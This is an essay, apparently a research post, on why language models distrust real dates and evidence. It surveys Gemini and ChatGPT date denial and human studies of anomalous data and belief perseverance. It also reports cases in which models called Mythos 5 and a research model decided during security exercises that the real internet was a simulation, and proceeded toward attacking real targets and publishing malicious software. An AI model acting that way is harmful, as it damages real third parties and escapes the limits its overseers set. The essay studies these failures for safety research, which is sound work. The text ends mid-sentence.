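On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying out Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. When he told it the date, the model rejected it. According to the news site BusinessGhana, the model's main training data ended in 2024, and it assumed that was still the current year. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. The model accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and pointed out "dead giveaways" in the images.

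Then Karpathy noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the news for itself and conceded, "My internal clock was wrong."

The model's doubt was partly reasonable. Everything it had seen until then had come from one person, and a trick by that person would explain twenty articles as easily as one, so more articles gave it no independent evidence. The model changed its mind when it got a search tool, which was a separate source of information.

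Gemini's claim to have found dead giveaways in the images is harder to defend. If you are already confident that an image is fake, you will naturally read an odd shadow as a sign of fakery. But that reading comes from your prior, so citing the shadow as further evidence counts the prior twice. A careful reasoner in Gemini's position could have said that the images were probably fake, but it could not have found proof of this in them, because they were genuine.

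Doubting the date is harder to excuse when the evidence doesn't all come through a single untrusted channel. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair (2025) describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. Google's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, gave the correct date of 18 November 2025, but in its chain of thought the model decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also thought that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was made up. In another conversation, it denied in its reasoning that Gemini 3 existed.

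Users were still reporting this in February 2026, even with search turned on. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini gave the right name, but its reasoning described the news pages it had found as possibly satire or an alternate reality. These reports come from people who noticed something odd and posted it, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

OpenAI's ChatGPT made a related mistake in January 2026. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots about the capture. According to Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". It then blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to the AI critic Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity's chatbot also got the story wrong, but Anthropic's and Google's did not.

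WIRED called such answers expected behaviour because the models' training data end at a certain point. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT did not know about the raid, but it does not justify denying that the raid happened. A model will have no memory of an event from after its training whether or not the event took place, so the missing memory is no evidence either way. Before searching, ChatGPT had grounds to find the story surprising and to say that it could not confirm it.

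### What date a model should expect

A human writer can accurately estimate today's date from the latest events they know about. A model trained on human writing could easily learn to do the same, but its estimate would be too early, because developers need months to turn training data into a product and people then use that product for a year or more.

Models also tend to underestimate how recent their training data is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates that developers publish with the ones models give when asked. It lists January 2025 as Claude Sonnet 4's official cutoff, but the model gave April 2024. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, when the correct answer was August 2023. A likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before the cutoff.

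The two errors add up. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, 13 months after the model's own estimate of its training cutoff. If people then used it for a year, the typical conversation took place about 19 months after that estimated cutoff. A model that assumes the current date is in the last month it remembers well will be wrong throughout its deployment.

The mere fact that a date is later than the training cutoff doesn't make it more likely that a situation is staged. Real use always comes after the training data end, so the probability of seeing such a date is practically 1 if the situation is real, and it can't be higher if the situation is staged. Mythos 5 was therefore wrong to treat the year 2026 as a sign of simulation. A date decades after the cutoff could be evidence of staging, and so could a date before the cutoff, which a model should never see in real use unless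 a clock is wrong.

Some tests do use dates like that. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 forecasting questions about events that had already been decided, and told them to use only what they could have known before an earlier date. A model that saw such a prompt and suspected a test would be right. The date in an ordinary system prompt usually deserves more trust, because in many open models software fills it in from the computer's clock (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, *The Date You Didn't Set*, 2026).

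### How much the doubt affects answers

Chatbots handle current news well when they can search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The questions stated the date. Four of the six scored above 90%, including Gemini 3 Pro, the model in most stories of date denial, which scored 93.7%. More than 70% of all errors came from failing to find the right source. Without search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%.

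What Gemini wrote in its chain of thought that month seldom stopped it from picking the right answer, but the multiple-choice format made this easier. A question about an event presupposes that the event happened, and a model that thinks it is playing along with a fiction can still choose the option that matches the search results.

Models express this doubt when asked about it directly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked recent models whether news passages were fabricated, and the models said yes to nearly half of the genuine news from after their training. Yet when the models made forecasts, they followed the articles they retrieved. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, since people rarely ask whether a passage is fabricated without a reason. But if the figure is anywhere near models' actual trust in unfamiliar news, that trust is close to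 the even chance in the example above, where a single article barely changed a firm belief about the year.

Models can avoid outright denial. In the same study, five models from different developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered "unknown" to every question about 20 dated events of 2026 when they had no access to news.

### Why models distrust the date

The simplest explanation is a conflict between stored knowledge (what the model learned in training) and context (the text in front of it). But in the earlier research that Zhang and Stadie summarise, models tended to follow the context when the two conflicted, as long as the context was coherent. The date may be an exception because a model has more than one sense of it.

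Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested which year models treat as the current one, both by asking them directly and by having them continue fragments such as "In 2019 there". A model that continues with "was" is treating 2019 as past, while "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. The year in which the tense switches shows where the model implicitly places the present. In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the switch came within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

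The researchers then changed the current year in the system prompt, testing 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, a small model they had trained with such prompts gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases. Among newer models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, the best result for matching the implied year to the prompt was 53%. Neither training on text with shifted dates nor directly editing the model's weights reliably changed the stated and implied years together.

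So a model can state that it is 2025 while its grammar still puts 2025 in the future. Gemini seems to have reconciled the two by deciding to edit a newsletter as fiction set in 2025. The comparison is loose because the largest of these models was far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and because it is reasonable for a model to ignore a prompt claiming that it is 2223. Zahran and colleagues found something similar in behaviour when they varied the date in the prompts of six open models. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any date between 2024 and 2026, but certain dates far from the stated cutoff, including one in 1963 and one in 3846, lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by up to 36.5 percentage points, mostly because the models refused to answer.

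Training against manipulation could also contribute. Developers want models to resist users who feed them false claims, and a model that has learned this too well might treat any startling news as a trick. Gemini's accusations against Karpathy fit this explanation, but the broader evidence fits less well because chatbots often accept false claims. When Suzgun and colleagues added a small false detail to their questions, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and models accepted the falsehood up to 64% of the time. Training might still have taught models to doubt very surprising claims without making them doubt slightly surprising ones.

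A third possibility is that models have learned from test prompts that the date is often made up. Researchers do write such prompts, as the experiments with years up to 2250 show. Training could also teach denial more directly. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes a forecasting method in which a critic marks an answer wrong if it treats an event after a stated cutoff as having already happened. A model that applied this lesson in ordinary conversation would respond much as ChatGPT did about Maduro. Neither Google nor OpenAI has said whether it trained its models on anything like this.

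An experiment could separate these explanations. If the cause is a stored sense of the present, models should resist a date more the further it is from their training cutoff, no matter who states it. If the cause is training against manipulation, the source should matter most, and models should resist a user's claim more than a search result. Karpathy's experience suggests training against manipulation, while the February reports suggest a stored sense of the present.

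### Doubt without a task to protect

Gemini had nothing to gain by rejecting the date. Karpathy had not given it a goal that would be unreachable if the year were 2025, and it could edit Blair's newsletter equally well as fact or fiction. The closest thing it had to a stake was its earlier insistence that the year was 2024. Even so, like Mythos 5 and the research model during their attacks, it treated real websites as imitations and genuine details as signs of fakery in its reasoning. A strong prior and an extra assumption that is easy to add are enough to produce this pattern, so the pattern alone is poor evidence of a motive in the cybersecurity cases.

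Gershman's answer to his critics suggests how to look for something more. In fresh conversations, researchers could ask a model how probable a simulation is before it sees any evidence, and how likely each observation would be in a simulation and in reality. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should have concluded from its own estimates, and compare that with what it concluded during the task. Anthropic did part of this when it had separate copies of Mythos 5 judge the tool outputs one at a time, but that leaves out the prior. A model that started with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation could agree that each output looked real and still be right to doubt that its situation was real until enough such outputs had accumulated.

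## Explaining away evidence that does not fit

Psychologists have studied how people handle unexpected observations since at least the 1940s, and the best-known experiment used playing cards. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five cards each through a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a controlled length of time. Between one and four were trick cards with the colour of the suit reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After every glimpse the students reported what they thought they saw, and a card counted as recognised after two correct reports in a row.

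On average, the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they still could not recognise a tenth of the trick cards at one second.

Most often, the students mistook the trick card for a normal one. All but one of the 28 did this at least once. Shown a red six of spades, a student would report, fairly confidently, the six of spades or the six of hearts. With red trick cards, half of the students also reported a compromise between the card and their expectations, such as a purple six of hearts or a six of clubs lit by red light. Sixteen became thoroughly confused at some point, including one who said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Six noticed that the symbols were pointing the wrong way but still named the wrong suit, and two of those six never identified their cards correctly.

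A mistake could also persist. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Hearts and spades have similar outlines, so every new glimpse partly confirmed the error. Bruner and Postman thought the greatest barrier to recognition was the tendency to settle on an interpretation after very little confirmation.

Practice with normal cards did not help. Students who had seen only normal cards needed 420 milliseconds to recognise their first trick card, while those who had already identified two or three trick cards needed only 84. The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers, because these averages do not fit the overall figure of 114 milliseconds when every student had a slow first trick card. A model that has trained mostly in simulations is in a similar position to the first group when it reaches a real system.

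Bruner and Postman's experiment is better evidence that expectations slow recognition than that people resist the unexpected. They described the students' behaviour as resistance, but someone who has handled normal cards all their life and glimpses a red blur has good reason to say "heart". FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one later version of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

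A reasoning model also has the full text of each tool output in its context until the next compaction, rather than just a glimpse of it. Its situation is therefore closer to that of people judging evidence they have read and understood.

### Eight responses to an anomaly

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected cases from the history of science and from classrooms in which people encountered data that contradicted their theories. They sorted the responses into seven types. After testing the list, they added an eighth in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

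| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the data | Luis Alvarez reported unusual amounts of iridium in rock from the end of the dinosaurs' era, which suggested a meteor impact. At a later conference on mass extinctions, with Alvarez present, nobody mentioned iridium. |
| Rejecting the data | Students believed that a light bulb uses up current. When meters showed the same current on both sides of the bulb, some said the apparatus was "bust". |
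| Professing uncertainty about the data | A scientist who cannot find a mistake in a startling result says "I'm not convinced". (The 1993 list counted this as rejection.) |
| Excluding the data from the theory's domain | Children who thought that blocks balance in the middle tried some with a weight hidden at one end. They declared these blocks impossible to balance and stopped worrying about them. |
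| Holding the data in abeyance | A student read about quantum experiments that clashed with his view of reality, and wrote that he would give his answer in 20 years. |
| Reinterpreting the data | Some scientists accepted that the iridium was there but suggested that it had seeped down from the limestone above. |
| Making a peripheral change to the theory | An opponent of Galileo saw mountains on the moon through the telescope. He decided that they lay inside a transparent crystal sphere, so that the moon was still perfectly round. |
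| Changing the theory | After more than a decade of experiments, leading chemists gave up the phlogiston theory of burning one by one and accepted Lavoisier's oxygen theory. |

The person gives up a core belief only in the last case. The categories also distinguish rejecting data from reinterpreting them, which are easy to confuse. Someone who rejects data denies that they are valid, while someone who reinterprets them accepts that they are valid but explains them without changing the theory.

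*Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) reports how often 54 undergraduates responded in these ways. The students read that a meteor had caused the mass extinction, then read two findings that contradicted this. Some first read five pages of varied evidence for the meteor theory, and others read only about the iridium evidence. Rejection was the most common response in both groups, at 57% and 54%. The students with more evidence for the theory changed their minds less often, as they should have (23% of responses, compared with 39%). Nobody ignored the findings, but the students had to rate each one, which made ignoring them difficult.

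Chinn and Brewer added a fact to some of the texts that would help a reader reject or reinterpret the findings, but only four students used it. The rest based their objections on what they already knew. One objected to a laboratory model of the impact because the earth was far too big for a small rock to represent it.

In another experiment, reported in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) gave some of their 64 students a finding from a single study and others the same finding from many scientists using two independent methods. The students believed both versions about equally. Of the 16 who rejected the stronger version, seven criticised one of the two methods and said nothing about the other. Whether students accepted the finding depended much more on which theory they favoured. Only four of the 32 firm believers in the meteor theory accepted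 the contrary finding, compared with six of the ten students who favoured the volcano theory.

Those students had chosen their own theories, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Brewer and Chinn (1994), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, avoided this problem by supplying the theory. They gave 48 students a persuasive case either that dinosaurs were warm-blooded or that they were cold-blooded, followed by a new finding. Another 24 students read only the finding. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the finding averaged 7.8 among students given no theory, 8.0 among those whose theory it supported and 6.0 among those whose theory it contradicted. Almost all of the effect therefore came from students giving less credence to a finding that contradicted their theory.

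But the students may have been right to rate the contrary finding lower. If a theory and a finding cannot both be true, good evidence for the theory is also evidence against the finding. Suppose the ratings are probabilities and the students were 78% sure of their theory, which roughly fits the gap between their ratings of it and its rival. By the formula that Gershman uses for a belief and an auxiliary assumption, their confidence in the finding should then have dropped from 78% to about 44%. It dropped only to 60%. This check is rough because ratings are not really probabilities, but it shows that a lower rating for contrary evidence is not enough to establish bias.

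### When scientists set anomalies aside

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who made the card experiment famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought that scientists are often right to set an anomaly aside. In a passage that Chinn and Brewer quote, he wrote that "there are always some discrepancies" and that ordinary research usually resolves even the most stubborn ones in the end. A scientist who gave up a theory at every mismatch would never find out how much it could explain. The philosopher Karl Popper was appalled by this view because he thought it excused scientists from criticising their own assumptions.

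There is a statistical case for Kuhn's view. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer also quote, estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. But this policy would have dismissed Alvarez's iridium evidence.

Historical studies of how scientists treat anomalies have produced mixed results, according to Trickett, Trafton and Schunn. Some famous scientists made important discoveries by pursuing whatever surprised them. Michael Faraday seems to have looked for evidence for an idea early on and for evidence against it only later.

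The best data on how people explain away unexpected evidence come from scientists at work. Kevin Dunbar attended the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories, and *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed recordings of 12 of these meetings. The scientists discussed 417 experimental results, of which 223 contradicted their predictions. At first they blamed the method for 196 of these, suspecting, for instance, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They considered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

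This looks like the students' habit of rejecting unwelcome data, but the scientists then checked 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of them recurred. For those 84, they offered 51 theoretical explanations and only 33 methodological ones. The other 70 did not recur, which suggests that the scientists' first suspicion was often correct. In interviews, they also said that experiments often go wrong for dull reasons.

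Fugelsang and colleagues had 32 people judge whether a pill made patients happy. At first, participants discounted data that clashed with what they had read about how the pill worked, but this bias shrank considerably by the time they had seen 40 patients.

Mythos 5 also began with a sensible suspicion, but unlike the biologists, it never checked that suspicion systematically, and the suspicion did not weaken as the anomalies accumulated. Being wrong also risked more harm, because Mythos 5 was preparing to publish malicious software, while a biologist who shelves an odd result for a month usually harms nobody.

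### The same responses in Claude's reasoning

The passages that Anthropic published from the models' reasoning fit most of Chinn and Brewer's categories, and reinterpretation is the most common. After finding several real internet domains, Mythos 5 wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." It was also reinterpreting evidence when it treated the security companies' scanners as scripted actors, because it accepted that something had installed its package. The research model did the same at action 635, when it took one service's behaviour as a sign that the replica was faithful.

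Some responses went further and rejected the evidence. When Anthropic interrupted a replay at action 81 to ask how likely the target was to be real, Mythos 5 answered 5%, claiming that the certificate chain was fake and the clock was simulated, but both were real. The research model suspected that someone was intercepting its traffic and substituting false certificates, though it later admitted it had no evidence of this.

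Chinn and Brewer knew of no psychology experiment in which participants dismissed the data as a hoax, so they took their example from a chemistry lesson, where several students accused the teacher of rigging the balance after heated steel wool gained weight. Fraud is a much more natural suspicion for a model in a security test, because someone has usually built its surroundings to look like something they are not.

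In a few passages, Mythos 5 came close to exclusion by treating the question of what was real as irrelevant to its work. At action 60, it noted that an outside service worked, whether it was simulated or real, and moved on. Anthropic found five such remarks, none made while the model was considering a harmful action.

The research model's theory that it was inside a sealed replica is a good example of a peripheral change. Its core belief was that everything it could reach belonged to the exercise. When it found far more internet than an ordinary exercise would contain, it kept this belief and assumed the exercise was larger. It did the same when it found strangers' machines near its lost target and decided that they belonged to other teams.

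The clearest change of theory came when the research model recognised a real company and stopped, but even that change may not have lasted. When Anthropic questioned the model at points just after this, it always said its targets were real. At a few later points, it said so only about 10% to 30% of the time.

None of the published excerpts clearly shows abeyance, in which a model keeps its belief but accepts that some evidence is unexplained for now. That would have been the safest way to keep believing in the simulation. A model can still think the internet around it is probably fake, note that a certificate does not fit, and delay the upload until it can explain the certificate.

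Mythos 5's theory sometimes led to predictions that the model could have checked. At action 233 it thought there might be simulated text-message services, and at action 396 it thought the simulated cryptocurrency processor might have a developer's button for faking a payment, as simulations often do. Finding either would have supported the theory. But the model's long struggle to open an account was evidence against it, because someone designing an exercise around publishing a package would be unlikely to make the solver spend more than a thousand actions getting past sign-up forms. Mythos 5 does not seem to have taken this difficulty into account.

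Chinn and Brewer (2001) propose in *Models of data* that people test a finding by trying to think of another way it could have come about. This may be part of why the evidence was so easy to explain away. If you believe you are in a simulation, you can always think of another way, because whoever built the simulation could have put the finding there.

### Fifty thousand tokens of deliberation

The research model tested its surroundings and interpreted the evidence as fairly evenly split. It described 31% of what it found as signs of the real internet, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and did not classify the remaining 7%.

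The model's opinion was also unstable. Anthropic replayed the run up to many different points and asked the model whether its targets were real. During the deliberation, the share of yes answers ranged from none to all, depending on where the replay stopped. Once the model had decided that the targets were a replica, it almost always said no until it recognised the company, except during a brief stretch when it was wondering about its target's neighbours.

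At action 627, the model settled the matter by raising the possibility that the whole test was running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". The idea was attractive because a good enough replica would account for every genuine certificate. But the model had come to suspect a simulation partly because it had found flaws, such as a missing public file store. A perfect replica would not explain the missing file store, and a careless one would not explain the genuine certificate. The model treated both flaws and their absence as evidence of a simulation.

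One of the flaws was weak evidence. The reply that the model found suspiciously fast took a normal amount of time for the real internet, if the machines were reasonably close together.

When Anthropic replayed the deliberation from the same starting point, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. The mistake was therefore likely, but the evidence did not make it inevitable, because the model avoided it in the other replays.

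In another set of replays, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. The model interpreted these correctly every time, instead of explaining them away, and never tried to attack the real targets. It still continued the task, though, and always began looking for another target that was simulated and might be legitimate.

Afterwards, Anthropic told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. The model agreed at least partly every time, and fully in 60% of its answers. In 28%, it also changed its mind and concluded that its environment was real. In one answer, the model said it had held the evidence for reality to an impossibly high standard while accepting the evidence for a simulation at face value.

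This was a leading question, and a model may agree with a criticism just because someone makes it. The answers that also revised the conclusion are stronger evidence, because the question did not ask for a revision. The model's description of a double standard also fits what it wrote during its deliberation, regardless of what prompted the description.

### The same evidence, alone and in context

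Anthropic had separate copies of Mythos 5 judge the tool outputs from its run one at a time, and the copies called 79% of them signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated only three outputs, or about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The same test on the research model, covering only its deliberation, gave 66% for the separate copies and 31% for the model in context.

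The preceding text must therefore have caused the mistake, not a lack of ability, because the weights were the same. The design resembles the dinosaur experiment, in which some students also judged a finding without a theory in mind, but the change in Mythos 5's reading was far larger than the students' drop from 7.8 to 6.0.

Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic measured it. The separate copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run was working on its task and didn't have to comment. Leaving out the outputs where it said nothing doesn't narrow the gap much, because it still called fewer than 2% of the rest real. A more serious problem is that much of the 72% could reflect one early conclusion that the model kept repeating, rather than hundreds of separate misreadings. A model that has started calling its surroundings "the sim" will probably keep using the word in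 passing.

This objection applies less to the research model's result. The model was actively debating whether the internet was real, so its comments were closer to deliberate answers, and it still interpreted the evidence very differently than its separate copies did. Anthropic thinks this difference in circumstances also partly explains why Mythos 5 looks more biased than the research model.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence the Mythos 5 comparison covers. If three cases are 1.1% of the total, as Anthropic's chart shows, the total is only about 270 outputs, from a run of almost 1,900 actions.

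The 79% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how often separate copies say "real" when they see outputs from a well-made simulation. A verdict of "real" would be fairly strong evidence if that rate were 20%, but very weak evidence if it were 70%. In simulated exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues, most models called the internet services they reached real more often than simulated, which gives some reason to worry that the rate is high.

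Language models also did much of the grading. Anthropic wrote the graders' instructions and read outputs they flagged, but it could not check everything by hand. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides equally. That reasoning applies less well here, because one figure comes from verdicts the copies gave when asked, and the other from a grader's classification of the model's unprompted remarks. A grading error could therefore change one figure without changing the other. Only an enormous error could explain the whole gap between 79% and 1%, but a smaller one could explain the gap between 66% and 31%.

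Even if all the numbers are accurate, Mythos 5 may have been right to judge some outputs differently from its copies, which had not read its instructions and so had less reason to expect a simulation. A fairer test would show each copy the original instructions and one output, without the reasoning in between. If the copies still mostly said "real", the instructions could not explain the difference, which would probably come from the model's own earlier reasoning.

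But by the time outside scanners installed its package, Mythos 5's context contained the results of well over a thousand actions on the internet as well as its instructions. Separate copies of the model would presumably have called most of these results real. Unless Mythos 5 had good reason to believe in a near-perfect replica, all this evidence should have made it more confident that the internet was real than any copy that had seen only one result. Instead, it acknowledged the possibility of real harm less and less often over most of the run.

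## Holding on to a first belief

Mythos 5 kept believing in a simulated internet long after its own observations had undermined the false statement in its prompt. Such belief perseverance is hard to demonstrate in everyday life, because when a friend loses an argument but keeps their opinion, nobody can say exactly how much the opinion should have changed. Experimenters got around this by inventing the evidence for a belief and then retracting all of it, after which the belief should return to where it started.

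### Taking back the evidence

The best-known version of this design comes from Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. They gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. The experimenter told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only ten right. The experimenter then revealed that these scores had been assigned at random in advance and had nothing to do with the students' answers. Finally, the students estimated how well they had really done and how well they would do on a similar task.

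Even after this disclosure, students given the high fake score rated themselves better at the task than students given the low score did, though the two groups' estimates should have been about the same. In a second experiment, observers who had watched both the feedback and the disclosure made the same mistake about the person they watched. The two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all of them female.

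A longer debriefing, in which the experimenter also explained how impressions can outlast their evidence, generally corrected the students' views of themselves. Later work mostly supports this. According to Greenspan and Loftus (2022), most early studies found that standard debriefings did not fully undo an experiment's effects on people, and researchers have since tried more thorough ones. In a doctoral dissertation, Miketta found that when an experiment had threatened people's self-image, they still showed unwanted effects a day or more after debriefing.

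People care about their own abilities, so wounded or flattered pride could explain some of this. An experiment on a subject hardly anyone cares about is a better guide to language models.

### Explaining a belief helps it survive

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) studied beliefs about whether people who like taking risks make good firefighters. They gave Stanford students two invented case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one, with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of the students the successful man was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one.

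In the second experiment, some students wrote an explanation of the pattern they had found. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious and that chance had decided which pattern they saw. Other students heard the same disclosure without having written anything, and a third group heard no disclosure. All the students then gave their own opinions on how risk-taking relates to success. The table shows the gap between the opinions of students who had seen opposite patterns. A gap of zero would mean that the cases no longer influenced those opinions.

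| What the students estimated | No disclosure | Disclosure after writing an explanation | Disclosure without writing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more often good firefighters choose the risky answer on the test (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| The same for five new test questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Success of four new trainees (largest possible gap: 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

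On the new test questions, 84% of the original gap survived among students who had written an explanation, compared with 45% among those who had not. When the researchers questioned the students afterwards, all could describe the disclosure accurately and none doubted it. They thought that the pattern they had seen was the true one and that the two invented cases made no difference. One student, who had seen risk-takers succeed, warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

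Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has written that firefighters must brave danger to save lives still has that argument after the case histories are withdrawn. A student who saw the opposite pattern can argue equally well that a firefighter who rushes in without thinking gets people killed. *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance* describes a follow-up with the same firefighter example that tested whether belief depends on how easily arguments for each side come to mind. Asking people to explain the opposite outcome as well tends to make the first belief less persistent.

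Keeping some of the belief can be reasonable. The case histories may have led a student to notice a real cause that she had overlooked, and it would be silly to forget it just because the cases were invented. But she failed to consider how she came to make the argument. The experimenter had in effect chosen her side at random. She would have found an equally good argument for the other side, and an argument that you could have produced whichever side was true should not move you much.

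The experiment had only ten students in each group, and on the first measure in the table, the effect of writing an explanation was not statistically significant on its own. Replication Index cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of originally significant claims replicated, so caution is sensible with results from so few students. No group wrote an explanation without then hearing the disclosure, so writing may have strengthened the belief beforehand instead of protecting it afterwards. In either case, the students who had explained the pattern held the belief more strongly at the end, when they no longer had evidence for it.

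### A hypothesis about written reasoning

A reasoning model writes explanations for much of its run, and they become part of its input. One hypothesis is that when a model explains why its surroundings must be simulated, it gives itself more reasons to believe this, which remain when its original reasons fail. The research model may have done this when it proposed a sealed replica to make sense of mixed evidence.

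Models differ from the students in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. A student has to remember her explanation, while a model can reread its exact words. Compaction could strengthen the effect if it keeps the explanation but drops the observations. Before compaction, though, a model can also reread the original evidence and any correction, and compare them. People often can't, and some psychologists think memory accounts for part of their trouble with corrections, because a familiar claim comes to mind automatically while remembering that it was false takes effort.

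Researchers could use resampling to test whether explanations protect a belief. They would take a transcript in which a model has explained why the internet is simulated, and add a message in which the operator says that the prompt was wrong and the internet access is real. They would keep the explanations in one version and cut them from another, leaving every tool output in both. If explanations do protect a belief, the model should accept the correction less readily when they are kept.

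### Corrections that leave a gap

A second line of research concerns the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information from a story after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet. A later one corrected this and said the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards what could have caused the explosions, or why an insurer might refuse to pay, many people still mentioned the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction.

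People relied on the false report much less when the correction also suggested another cause, such as arson. Saying only that the closet was empty leaves the fire unexplained, and people seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. A 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies by Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't entirely remove it.

A model that finds itself on the real internet similarly lacks an explanation for why the prompt said there was no access. In the Anthropic incidents, the reason was a misunderstanding between two companies, which the models had no way of knowing about. Telling a model that a target is real might therefore work better if the message also explains that someone set up the test incorrectly. Järviniemi and colleagues' notes about the software maintainer made Mythos 5 answer more accurately when asked, so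 the problem in that case was mostly what the model did with the correction.

### How strongly people resist

People also judge new evidence by whether it agrees with what they already believe. In the 1979 death penalty experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave participants two studies, one comparing murder rates before and after a change in the law and the other comparing neighbouring states. They swapped the results between the two methods, so that each method supported deterrence for some participants and contradicted it for others. Participants tended to find a method convincing when its result agreed with their view and to pick out its flaws when it didn't. This is called biased assimilation, and Jern and colleagues showed that some of it can be rational.

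The more famous finding, that both sides became more extreme, has weaker support. Lord and colleagues asked participants how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. When Miller and colleagues did a similar experiment in 1993, they found polarisation mainly in participants' self-reports.

The idea that evidence can push people the wrong way became popular again after Nyhan and Reifler published an experiment in 2010. They found that some conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction, which they called a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) chose 52 political issues on which backfire seemed likely and tested corrections with more than 10,100 people. They found no correction that produced it, and on average people moved towards the facts. Nyhan has since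 written that backfire effects are rare and don't explain why political misperceptions last.

A much older case has also been discredited. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Riecken and Schachter described a small group around a Chicago woman, Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world in December 1954. When no flood came, according to the book, the believers became more committed and started seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support the theory of cognitive dissonance. The theory's main laboratory method has done poorly in a replication across 39 laboratories, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

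In 2025 Thomas Kelly published *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, based on newly opened archives. He found that the group had sought converts well before the prophecy failed, and that most of its members soon gave up their beliefs. The researchers had also interfered with the group, as their undercover observers made up psychic messages and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. Martin did continue as a spiritual teacher for decades, so at least one person kept her wider beliefs, but the main claim of *When Prophecy Fails* was about the group.

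The remaining evidence from humans supports a milder effect than doubling down. People tend to change their minds in the right direction but not far enough, especially when they already have an explanation for their first belief. Even in the firefighter experiment, the disclosure moved opinions in the right direction.

### A test for belief entrenchment

With language models, researchers can look for a related fault without knowing the right answer to a question. They rely on the Bayesian rule behind Dorst's objection, which mathematicians call the martingale property: your present confidence should not predict the direction of your next change of mind. In symbols, if *b* is the present probability and Δ*b* the change to come,

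E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They asked a model many questions and recorded how probable an answer seemed at one point in its reasoning (*b*) and how much the probability changed afterwards (Δ*b*). They then fitted a straight line through the points. The score is the slope of the line:

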